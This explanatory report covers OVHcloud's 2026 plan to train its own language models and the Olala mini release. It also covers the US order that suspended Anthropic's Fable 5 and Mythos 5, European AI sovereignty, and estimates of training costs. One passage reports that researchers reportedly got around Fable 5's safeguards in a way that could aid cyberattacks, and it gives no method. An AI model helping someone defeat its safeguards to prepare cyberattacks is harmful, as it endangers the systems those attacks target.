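# OVHcloud's plan to build its own AI models and compete with Mistral

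## What OVHcloud announced in June 2026

OVHcloud, a French company that rents out computing power, is the largest cloud provider of European origin. On 17 June 2026, its founder and chief executive, Octave Klaba, told Reuters that the company would train its own advanced AI language models. That would make it a competitor of Mistral, a French startup that already develops such models. On 17 November, OVHcloud announced its first, a small model called Olala mini 7A1B.

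A cloud provider owns computers in data centres and rents them to customers who would rather not buy and run their own. OVHcloud's biggest business is what it calls private cloud, mostly servers that one customer has to itself. Private cloud brought in 60 per cent of revenue in the spring of 2026, according to OVHcloud's *Acceleration of growth in the third quarter* (2026). Public cloud, where customers share machines and rent more or less capacity as they need it, brought in 23 per cent and was growing by a fifth a year. The rest came from domain names, web hosting and similar services.

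OVHcloud runs 46 data centres on four continents and employs more than 3,000 people. Its *2026 Universal Registration Document*, an annual filing made in November, lists over 500,000 servers and 1.7 million customers. Revenue for the financial year to 31 August 2026 was 1.145 billion euros, according to Begeek's *Ensemble des objectifs 2026 atteints* (2026). By the end of that year, monthly revenue had passed 100 million euros, a pace of about 1.2 billion a year, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud posts 11% revenue increase in fiscal Q4*.

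The Klabas, a Franco-Polish family, started the company as OVH in 1999, according to fDi Magazine's *OVH the next global ISP*. The company still uses that name in some announcements. Octave Klaba returned as chief executive in October 2025, when the board gave him both that post and the chair (OVHcloud, 2025). The AI plan came eight months later.

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. According to ActuIA's *Mistral AI*, they aimed to make Europe a major force in AI by developing advanced, open language models.

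### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is often a word or part of one. This lets it answer questions, write and code. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. Olala mini has 7 billion parameters.

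Parameters typically start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the developer's computers process a huge body of general text. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant or adapt it to a particular field, and developers call much of this work fine-tuning.

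Because pre-training is expensive, many companies fine-tune a model that someone else has pre-trained. Training from scratch means pre-training a new model, which costs much more but lets the developer choose the model's design and the text it is trained on.

The cheaper route is possible because some developers publish their models' parameters, also known as weights. Anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Companies often call them "open source", although stricter definitions of that term also require the training code and information about the training data.

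A frontier model is one of the most capable models in the world at a given time. Company announcements often use the term more loosely, and the difference matters for OVHcloud's plan.

### What Klaba told Reuters

The interview took place at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. In *France's OVHcloud plans frontier AI models to become Europe's second LLM player*, Marchandon paraphrases Klaba on the plan to train frontier models. None of the direct quotations includes the word "frontier" or the claim to be Europe's second developer. Marchandon explains frontier models as the most advanced large-scale systems, which developers build from scratch with vast amounts of data and computing power. This explanation conflates how good a model is with how it was made. A company can train a model from scratch that is far worse than the best in the world, so training from scratch is not evidence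 that a model is among the most advanced.

Some of Klaba's statements were also much firmer than others. In one, he said that a model had already finished pre-training on Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer, and he linked this work to Dragon LLM, a startup that OVHcloud had recently bought. So by June the team had completed the longest stage of making at least one model. But Marchandon does not report that model's name or size, and Klaba cautioned that OVHcloud was not yet ready to make detailed claims about performance. The model was probably Olala mini or an early form of it, because OVHcloud's *OVH announces Olala mini 7A1B* lists Jupiter among the three public supercomputers that the company used for Olala mini.

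Klaba's clearest promise was that OVHcloud would not use client data to train its models, and Marchandon reports no condition attached to this. The promise matters more for a cloud provider than for most AI developers, because customers already keep their files and databases on its servers. The only hint in the interview about what the models would learn from instead is that Klaba listed synthetic (computer-generated) data among the things that had made training cheaper.

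Klaba also said OVHcloud would launch a family of models rather than a single one. He argued that the major developers all release several models because each suits a particular purpose. "There's no one model that does all the magic alone," he said. This is a fair description of how the large laboratories work. It also makes the plan easier to begin and harder to judge from outside, because OVHcloud can count a small specialised model as the first of the family, even though a frontier model may come years later or never.

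OVHcloud intends to open-source its models once they perform well enough. Klaba said the timing was uncertain: "We'll see when we're good enough to open source them". He set no threshold, leaving OVHcloud to decide when a model is good enough. In June, therefore, nobody outside the company could tell what would trigger a release or hold OVHcloud to one.

Klaba said that AI was entering a "second wave", in which new entrants build on the groundwork of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. He thought a project that might once have cost about a billion euros was now possible for 150 to 200 million. In his account, Mistral is both a possible competitor and one of the pioneers that made competing affordable. He explained the motive by saying that without mastering the technology "we can't guarantee our future".

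OVHcloud had said some of this before the interview. In March, when it announced the Dragon LLM purchase, OVHcloud (2026) said that its new AI lab would "train and fine-tune" language models. In its half-year results of 9 April, OVHcloud (2026) also wrote of a second wave, and said that the barriers to developing and customising models had fallen sharply over two years. But the second wave it described in April consisted of established cloud companies investing in AI, and OVHcloud drew a more modest conclusion from it. The lab was to build services on "verticalized agentic AI", which means software for particular industries that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps. A company can offer such software using fine-tuned versions of other people's models. By June, OVHcloud had become more ambitious and wanted to be in the same business as Mistral.

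### What the interview left open

Marchandon's article gives no release date, model size or committed budget. Readers were most likely to miss the lack of a budget, because the cost estimate looks like one. Five days after the interview, ICTjournal's *OVHcloud investit jusqu'à 200 millions d'euros dans ses propres LLM* (2026) cited Reuters for a plan to invest between 150 and 200 million euros. But Reuters had reported that a developer could now attempt such a project for that sum. Klaba may well have had OVHcloud's own spending in mind, but a cost estimate does not commit the company to spending that amount.

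OVHcloud did not mention the plan to build frontier models in its third-quarter results or its account of VivaTech, both published the same month. The results came out on 25 June, eight days after the interview. In his statement there, Klaba covered the AI lab, the planned purchase of the voice-AI startup Gladia and a preview of OVHai Workspace, a set of office tools with AI agents. The company mentioned no money for training frontier models and kept its capital spending target at 33 to 35 per cent of revenue. In its account of VivaTech, OVHcloud (2026) wrote about the Workspace preview, quantum computing and a contract to supply cloud services to the EU institutions. It also listed Klaba's main-stage talk from the day after the interview, in a session billed as "Powering Sovereign AI", but did not mention new frontier models.

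It is unclear how much this silence means. The spending target covered a financial year that ended on 31 August, so a large training project starting in the autumn would not have affected it. Companies also tend to be more careful in financial releases than their chief executives are in interviews. Still, the silence suggests that in June the frontier plan was Klaba's stated direction for the company, and that OVHcloud had not yet turned it into a programme with a budget investors could follow.

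In his statement on the October results, which Begeek carried in full, Klaba described the AI strategy as redefined and said a deployment phase would begin in 2027. He also said the company's AI offer was meant for several kinds of customer, which limited the risk of its investments. He gave no figure for model training there either.

OVHcloud did not give model sizes until November. Olala mini has 7 billion parameters, and OVHcloud was also aiming for a model with at least 100 billion, or at least fourteen times as many, according to Rakt (2026) in *Une nouvelle IA française (qui n'est pas de Mistral) arrive*. These sizes gave outsiders something to check, which the June interview had not. OVHcloud also expected to have an improved version of Olala mini, numbered 1.1, by the end of 2026.

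### From the acquisition to the first model

- 25 March 2026: OVHcloud announces a binding agreement to buy Dragon LLM and launches its AI lab.
- 9 April: In its half-year results OVHcloud presents the lab as its part in a "second wave" of AI investment.
- 11 June: The company enters exclusive talks to buy Gladia, a Paris startup whose software turns speech into text, as OVHcloud's *OVH Groupe enters into exclusive negotiations to acquire Gladia* (2026) sets out.
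- 17 June: Klaba tells Reuters at VivaTech that OVHcloud plans to train frontier models.
- 25 June: OVHcloud publishes its third-quarter results and confirms its financial targets for the year.
- 20 October: With the annual results, Klaba announces a deployment phase for AI in 2027.
- 17 November: OVHcloud announces the Olala family and its first member, Olala mini 7A1B. A day later the model's parameters are still to come, according to ICTjournal's *OVHcloud dévoile un LLM compact destiné aux usages professionnels* (2026).
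- 19 November: OVHcloud launches Olala mini at its AI Summit and publishes it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as Goodtech's *OVHcloud lance Olala mini 7A1B* (2026) reports.

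## Why a cloud company wants models of its own

Klaba told Reuters that OVHcloud could not guarantee its future without mastering AI. His concern could have been commercial, because if customers rent computers mainly to run AI, a cloud company that only hosts other developers' models sells much the same product as its rivals. It could also have been about supply, because a company that depends on a foreign developer's model can lose access to it overnight. Five days before the interview, the US government had shown that this could happen. Marchandon wrote that the episode had made the search for alternatives to American and Chinese systems more pressing.

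OVHcloud's project predated the episode, since the lab dated from March. Klaba had been making the political argument for even longer. At the company's 2025 summit, he spoke of Europe's "political awakening to its digital dependency" (OVHcloud, 2025). In June, his customers saw the risk he had been describing actually happen.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.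 It therefore switched both models off for everybody, while its older models kept working.

Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government was concerned that somebody, reportedly researchers at Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards and could use the model to prepare cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It hardly matters to European customers who was right, because neither account involves anything they did.

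On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

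That agreement was part of a wider change. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the official scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders therefore do not know which models the rules cover, or whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A European ministry that relies on American models would want to know whether such sharing is allowed before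 it signs another contract.

### How a US order reaches a customer in Europe

Suppose that a company in Lyon has built a product on Fable 5.

1. The company's software sends each request over the internet to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back. The company never holds a copy of the model.
2. The US Commerce Department sends Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one particular exporter that it now needs a licence for one particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to consult anyone or publish it.
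3. The letter treats use of the model by a foreign person as an export. The company in Lyon is a foreign person, and so is a French engineer in California who is not a permanent resident.
4. Anthropic has to cut off foreign users or break US law. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes, and because it cannot tell its users apart by nationality, it cuts off all of them.
5. The product in Lyon stops working. The company there has received no letter and has no copy of the model to fall back on.

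The third step is legally doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic "releases" the technology to that user.

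None of this would have helped the company in Lyon much, because customers lost the service within hours and a lawsuit takes far longer. Legion, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after it lost access. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the theory.

A contract would not have kept the service running either, because a promise to a European customer does not release Anthropic from US law. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* (2026), thinks that Europe cannot build models to match Fable 5. He would rather secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His proposal would have to depend mainly on the trade threats, which a cloud company cannot make.

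### What "sovereign AI" consists of

OVHcloud calls both its cloud and its models "sovereign". The word covers several kinds of control, and a customer can have some without the others. The table compares three ways a European customer might use a model.

| | US model used over the internet | Another developer's open-weight model, hosted by OVHcloud | OVHcloud's own model, hosted by OVHcloud |
|---|---|---|---|
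| Where is the data? | Wherever the provider keeps it | OVHcloud's data centres | OVHcloud's data centres |
| Whose law binds the operator? | Mainly US law | Mainly French and EU law | Mainly French and EU law |
| Who can switch the model off? | The provider, if necessary on US orders | OVHcloud | OVHcloud |
| Who can train its successor? | The provider | The original developer | OVHcloud |
| Who makes the chips? | Mostly US companies | Mostly US companies | Mostly US companies |

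The last two columns differ in only one row. If OVHcloud trains its own model, it can decide whether to build a successor and what it will be like. All its other differences from a US provider come from owning the servers and being a French company.

In April 2026, seven months before OVHcloud announced a language model, the European Commission selected a group made up of OVHcloud, the French company Clever Cloud and Luxembourg's DEEP to supply sovereign cloud services to the EU institutions. The selection criteria included legal control, security, openness about dependencies and environmental performance, according to OVHcloud (2026).

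Even if a model is controlled from Europe, a French court or an EU regulator could order OVHcloud to stop offering it. Customers who want to rule out losing access can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model's weights once it has published them.

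Even with its own models, OVHcloud still depends on American chips. It trained Olala mini on Nvidia chips, which also power the Jupiter supercomputer. AI Endpoints, its service for renting out access to models, uses graphics processors and, under a decision made in November 2025, chips from SambaNova, a company in Palo Alto, California. The US government has far more experience controlling chips than models. It regularly sends "is informed" letters about chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and HSF Kramer note that Nvidia received one in 2025. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration went beyond China and set limits on chip exports country by country, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

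A chip embargo would take effect much more slowly than the order of 12 June. The chips OVHcloud has already installed would keep running, and so would the models on them. OVHcloud would have trouble when it needed more chips, for example to train a bigger model. So the one thing it gains by training its own models, control over the next model, depends on American suppliers.

### Why not just host other developers' models?

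OVHcloud could have most of these advantages without training its own models. Any cloud company can download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and charge for access. OVHcloud already does this, and chose SambaNova chips to run "the largest open-source models" (OVHcloud, 2025). Customers who were using such a model were not affected by the events of 12 June.

Hosted models can also be much stronger than anything OVHcloud has trained. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, by independent measures, the model is within one generation of the US frontier. Olala mini is far too small to perform at that level.

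The US government has so far done little to close off this option. It left open models outside its review scheme, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, and US export rules exempt software already in wide circulation. Sharma cites reports that the administration was considering using the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing a Chinese developer could make its next model harder to build, but would not remove copies of its current model from servers in France.

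A defender of Klaba's plan can reply that future models may not be open. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center that nobody should count on commercial companies to go on releasing open-weight models. If a developer kept its next model to itself, OVHcloud could still use and fine-tune the old one, but it would fall further behind with every release elsewhere. Hein concluded that Europe needs several developers of its own, which supports having a second one even if Mistral does well.

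Licences are a related worry, because a developer can publish a model and still restrict who may use it. In its 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models, Meta withheld the rights to the image-reading versions from companies based in the EU.

Another reason is to develop skills. When it bought Dragon LLM, OVHcloud described the new staff as experts in fine-tuning. Pre-training also takes people who can prepare the text and keep a long computation running on many machines at once. A company that has never pre-trained a model cannot start as soon as its supplier stops publishing them.

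The argument about licences is weak as long as many developers publish models, because OVHcloud can respond to a bad licence by choosing another model. The worry about future versions is more serious, but OVHcloud would run out of new models to host only if American, Chinese and European developers all stopped publishing at about the same time. Skills are the best reason to train, because they take time to build and OVHcloud would need them most when it could no longer get models elsewhere. Training is therefore a kind of insurance, and its value depends on how large a model the team could produce in an emergency. Olala mini is evidence that OVHcloud can complete the process at a small scale, but customers who had lost something like Kimi K3 would need a far more capable replacement.

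The order of 12 June is a good argument for OVHcloud's hosting business but a much weaker one for its AI lab. A customer who fears another withdrawal would do better today with a strong open-weight model on a European server, whoever trained it, than with Olala mini.

Klaba's commercial argument also has a gap. OVHcloud has published Olala mini's parameters, so other cloud companies can host the model too, and owning it does not give OVHcloud an exclusive product. OVHcloud's advantage is its team, because people who have built a model from the start know what went into it and can change more of it than people who received it finished. In March OVHcloud said that it wanted to offer generative AI for sensitive data, both in its cloud and on customers' own premises. A bank or a hospital might pay for the team's expertise, and this seems the most plausible way for the laboratory to cover its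 costs.

### How much demand there is

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the withdrawal illustrated why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that Europe has to develop and run capable models of its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment on the scale that created the European aircraft maker. The EU had presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty only days before the order, but Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of plans and speeches and lacks the technology that would make it independent.

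There is less evidence of actual purchases. The clearest case from 2026 is the Commission's contract, which shows that a large public customer will choose a supplier partly because it is European. Since the contract is for cloud services, it is not evidence that the customer cares who trained an AI model.

The fullest figures on the size of the possible market come from Mistral AI, which has an interest in it. Its white paper *European AI: A playbook to own it* says that non-EU providers supply over 80 per cent of Europe's digital infrastructure and that only 20 per cent of EU companies use AI. Public bodies in the EU buy goods and services worth about 2 trillion euros a year, and Mistral wants them to favour European suppliers in critical technologies, including AI. These figures indicate how much European companies could win if buyers changed their habits, but they are not a forecast of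 spending on European models. The only concrete budget the white paper proposes for such spending is at least 20 million euros a year from the EU institutions for European AI tools and staff training. Even if OVHcloud received all 20 million, the money would cover only 10 to 13 per cent of the 150 to 200 million euros that Klaba gave as the cost of a frontier project.

Mistral's proposal would probably help OVHcloud too. To count as European, a bidder would need to have its seat in the EU, be controlled by European owners and carry out a substantial part of its operations there. OVHcloud, a French company led by its founder, should have little trouble meeting these conditions. Because none of them concerns the origin of the model, the proposal as written would let OVHcloud bid as a European supplier while running Kimi K3, a non-European model, on its servers.

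## Whether 150 to 200 million euros is enough

According to Marchandon, Klaba claimed that a project that might once have cost about 1 billion euros "could now be attempted" for 150 to 200 million because of better chips, better training techniques and synthetic data.

This was a loose estimate, not a budget for OVHcloud. In the published interview, Klaba did not say whether a project means one model or a family of models, whether the money covers salaries, or how good the result has to be. "Attempted" is also weaker than "completed", since a developer can spend the whole sum and end up with a poor model. But outsiders can check whether the amount is reasonable, because the arithmetic of training is fairly simple.

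### What one training run costs

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, which is two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

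The rule counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token, because many recent models use a design called mixture of experts. Part of such a model consists of many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts take up memory but need almost no arithmetic for that token.

Take a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

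1. The run needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. The run then takes 2.25 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time.
3. That is 625,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. A cluster of 1,024 chips would finish in about 25 days.
4. At an assumed rent of 2 to 3 euros per GPU-hour, the run costs between 1.25 and 1.9 million euros.

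This is about 1 per cent of the lower end of Klaba's range. But the assumed speed is optimistic, as two real runs show. Training the small French model Luciole-1B took 41,962 GPU-hours on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, according to the *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base*. Trinity Large, from the American startup Arcee AI, is much bigger, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives its size and token count, and Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, notes that Arcee used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. The last column of the table is the FLOP divided by the chip time.

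| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the rule | GPU-hours | FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 10 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | 625,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ (assumed) |
| Luciole-1B, on H100 chips | 1 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 41,962 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Trinity Large, on B300 chips | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |

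Both teams got little more than half the assumed speed from each chip, or less, even though Arcee had much faster chips. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another, and small models and small experts do not use their full capacity. If the hypothetical run were equally slow, it would need about twice as many GPU-hours and cost 2.5 to 3.75 million euros. Klaba's lower figure of 150 million euros would pay for forty such runs at the higher cost.

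### Why training has become cheaper

Klaba's three causes each reduce a number in this calculation. Better chips make each operation cheaper, better techniques reduce the number of active parameters or tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and synthetic data can also reduce the number of tokens.

The B300 chips Arcee used were roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's previous generation, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. Arcee's Lucas Atkins estimated that the 33-day run would have taken two to three months on the older chips. Newer chips cost more per hour, so the bill falls by less than half. Atkins cared at least as much about saving time, because rivals would have moved on to a new generation of models before a slower run finished.

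Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which reduces the data they move and allows more operations per second, but makes rounding errors larger. Nvidia pre-trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on 20 trillion tokens partly in a 4-bit format. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that Nvidia kept the last 16 layers and several other components at higher precision, presumably because rounding errors do more harm there.

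OVHcloud has not yet gained much from either advance. It trained Olala mini on Nvidia's A100, H100 and GH200 chips, all older than the B300, and the model uses a 16-bit format. Klaba's argument about chips therefore applies mostly to models that OVHcloud has yet to train.

Mixture of experts is the training technique whose saving is easiest to quantify. If Trinity Large used all 400 billion of its parameters on every token, the same training run would need 31 times as much computing. That figure overstates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters would probably be better than Trinity Large. In a fair comparison, with a smaller model of equal ability, the saving would be well below 31-fold.

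Other designs need fewer training tokens to reach the same performance. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built Olmo Hybrid, which replaces part of the usual attention mechanism with layers that need less computation. Skila AI reported that it matched the score of the institute's earlier Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. If a token costs the same in both models, reaching that score costs about half as much. The saving was measured on a single test, however, and may differ for coding or mathematics.

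OVHcloud's own team has made a bigger claim. *Dragon 3B Base alpha*, published by the startup Dragon LLM before it became OVHcloud's laboratory, presents a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It describes the model as comparable to two others of similar size, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3, after training on a third to a fifth as much data. Dragon's average over seven tests was 73.3 per cent, against 71.6 for Qwen3-4B and 73.2 for SmolLM3.

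Dragon's lead over Qwen3-4B comes entirely from one test of completing everyday descriptions, where Dragon scores 17 points higher. On the other six tests, Qwen3-4B averages 74.4 and Dragon 73.5. Coming this close to Qwen3-4B with far less data is still a good result. However, the tests cover basic science questions, common sense, completing text and pulling facts out of documents. They don't show that the team could save as much data on a model that writes software or carries out long tasks, which is what companies now want from the best models.

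Synthetic data can lower training costs by fitting the same information into fewer tokens. Arcee used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. It and its partner DatologyAI used software to rewrite ordinary web text, such as blogs and Wikipedia articles, more compactly, rather than training a small model on a larger one's answers. Computing grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a model that learns the same facts from half as many tokens costs half as much to train.

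Rewriting the text also takes compute. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, so a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters would need at least 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens. That is 12 per cent of the compute used to pre-train Trinity Large. A developer can reuse the text for later models, so synthetic data makes more sense for a family of models, which Klaba wants, than for a single one.

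Klaba's estimate is right only if costs have fallen by a factor of five to seven. Chips that are twice as fast and designs that need half the tokens would together cut costs by a factor of nearly four if the chips did not also cost more. Condensed text and shorter numbers might account for the rest. Some of these savings probably overlap. An efficient design and condensed text both get more out of each token, so a model with one may gain less from the other. Even so, a fivefold fall in cost is believable for a model of fixed quality.

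### Why the whole budget is much larger than the final run

Developers pay for a great deal before and after the final training run, so a run that costs a few million euros doesn't show that 150 million is extravagant. Arcee was unusually open about its total costs. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes the company as saying that four models cost 20 million dollars, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. Lockwood says this spending covered six months.

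At 3 euros an hour, the 1.6 million GPU-hours of Trinity Large's pre-training would have cost about 4.9 million euros. That is 28 per cent of the total, or 17 million euros at the exchange rate in Marchandon's article. Arcee may well have paid more for its B300 chips, and at twice the price the share would be 56 per cent. So even at a small company trying to spend as little as possible, roughly half to three quarters of the money may have gone on things other than GPU time for pre-training.

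Some of the money goes on runs that fail. A large run can become unstable, with prediction errors suddenly jumping, and the team then has to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model or change the design. Arcee reported that all three Trinity models finished training without any such jumps. Lockwood suspects that Arcee had already paid for failed runs, because it changed the number of certain layers and the way the router works between its smaller models and the large one, probably in response to those failures. Arcee, which had never pre-trained anything comparable, wrote that "there was no guarantee this would work".

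Experiments usually cost more than failures. A team testing a new kind of layer has to train small models with and without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many improvements disappear as a model grows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and spending in AI, found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, synthetic data generation and similar work rather than final training runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai later disclosed their spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found the same pattern at both, although they are far smaller than OpenAI.

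Reinforcement learning after pre-training adds to the cost. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. It is expensive because the model must write long attempts, many of which fail, and because people must build the tasks and the scoring. Arcee gave its total of 20 million dollars while it was still working on a version of Trinity Large with this kind of training, so the figure may leave out part of the cost.

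AI developers tend to spend more on computing than on salaries. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's estimates that computing, including the computing used to answer customers' requests, made up 57 to 70 per cent of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. At Z.ai, research and training alone took 58 per cent of spending in the first half of the year, the largest such share of the three.

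As a cloud company, OVHcloud has some advantage over a startup that rents chips, because it could buy chips for training and later rent them to customers. SpaceX has done something similar at a far larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how it rents out part of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. The saving is smaller than it looks, since OVHcloud earns nothing from a chip while its own laboratory is using it.

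### What Olala mini probably cost

Olala mini has 1 billion active parameters. OVHcloud did not give the number of training tokens in its announcement, but 10 trillion is a reasonable assumption. Dragon LLM had planned to train its next models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on more than 10 trillion tokens. Arcee trained Trinity Nano on 10 trillion. Trinity Nano has 6 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, which makes it almost the same size as Olala mini.

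The rule then gives 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the optimistic speed of the hypothetical example, this would take about 42,000 GPU-hours and cost 83,000 to 125,000 euros. Luciole-1B is a better guide, because it has about as many active parameters and its developers trained it on one of the supercomputers that OVHcloud used. Their run covered half as many tokens in 41,962 GPU-hours, so 10 trillion tokens would take about 84,000 GPU-hours and cost up to 250,000 euros.

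OVHcloud's run may have been even slower. Its A100 chips are a generation older than the H100, and software for an unusual design is rarely fast at first. If the final run took twice as long as estimated from the Luciole figure, it would have cost at most about half a million euros.

OVHcloud received computing time worth 7 million euros through public grants. The final pre-training run of Olala mini would account for about half a million euros of that, or 7 per cent, if the team trained on 10 trillion tokens, and about a fifth if it trained on 30 trillion. In either case, most of the computing time must have gone to other work.

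OVHcloud gave only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it went to experiments and how much to earlier models. The Dragon model alone would account for about as much computing as Olala mini. By the rule, the Dragon model's 3 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens come to 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, if it uses all its parameters for every token. Olala mini is more than twice as large and probably learned from nearly three times as much text with about the same computing, which illustrates what mixture of experts saves. The 7 million may not cover the Dragon model, because Dragon LLM credited the Leonardo supercomputer, which is not among the three OVHcloud named for Olala mini.

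Either way, the proportions are similar to those at larger developers. Estimating a larger model's budget from the cost of the final run alone could therefore give a figure that is far too low. Olala mini's pre-training cost perhaps a quarter of a million euros, so a final run a hundred times as expensive would cost about 25 million. If the ratio of total computing to final run stayed the same, total computing would cost about 700 million, well beyond Klaba's range. In practice the ratio should fall, because much of what the team learned about its design carries over to larger models, but nobody outside OVHcloud can tell by how much.

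### What the sum can buy

Arcee is the best evidence in Klaba's favour. His 150 to 200 million euros would pay for nine to twelve projects the size of Arcee's, which produced a 400-billion-parameter model built to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus on agent tasks. But Arcee took a large risk. The Decoder reported that it spent about half of all the venture capital it had raised on the project.

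One can also estimate from the budget how large a model a developer could train. If a developer has 150 million euros and spends 58 per cent of it on research and training compute, as Z.ai did, it has 87 million for computing. Suppose a fifth of that, about 17 million, goes to the final run of the largest model. At 3 euros an hour and the speed of the Luciole run, the developer could afford about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model with 35 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters. The fifth is a guess, but even a tenth would pay for a bigger run than Arcee's.

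According to Rakt, OVHcloud is aiming for a model of at least 100 billion parameters. It can therefore afford one at Klaba's price, with money left over for smaller models in the same family. Whether the model would be good depends more on the team and the data than on the budget.

A budget of 150 to 200 million euros cannot pay for a model that competes with the best from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That is about 43 billion euros, or 118 million euros a day, so Klaba's budget would last OpenAI less than two days. OpenAI also uses this computing to serve its customers, so Anthropic's spending on training is a closer comparison. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about 9.7 billion dollars in 2025, including 4.1 billion on training models. Klaba's budget is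 4 to 6 per cent of that training bill, and the leading developers have been adding computing since.

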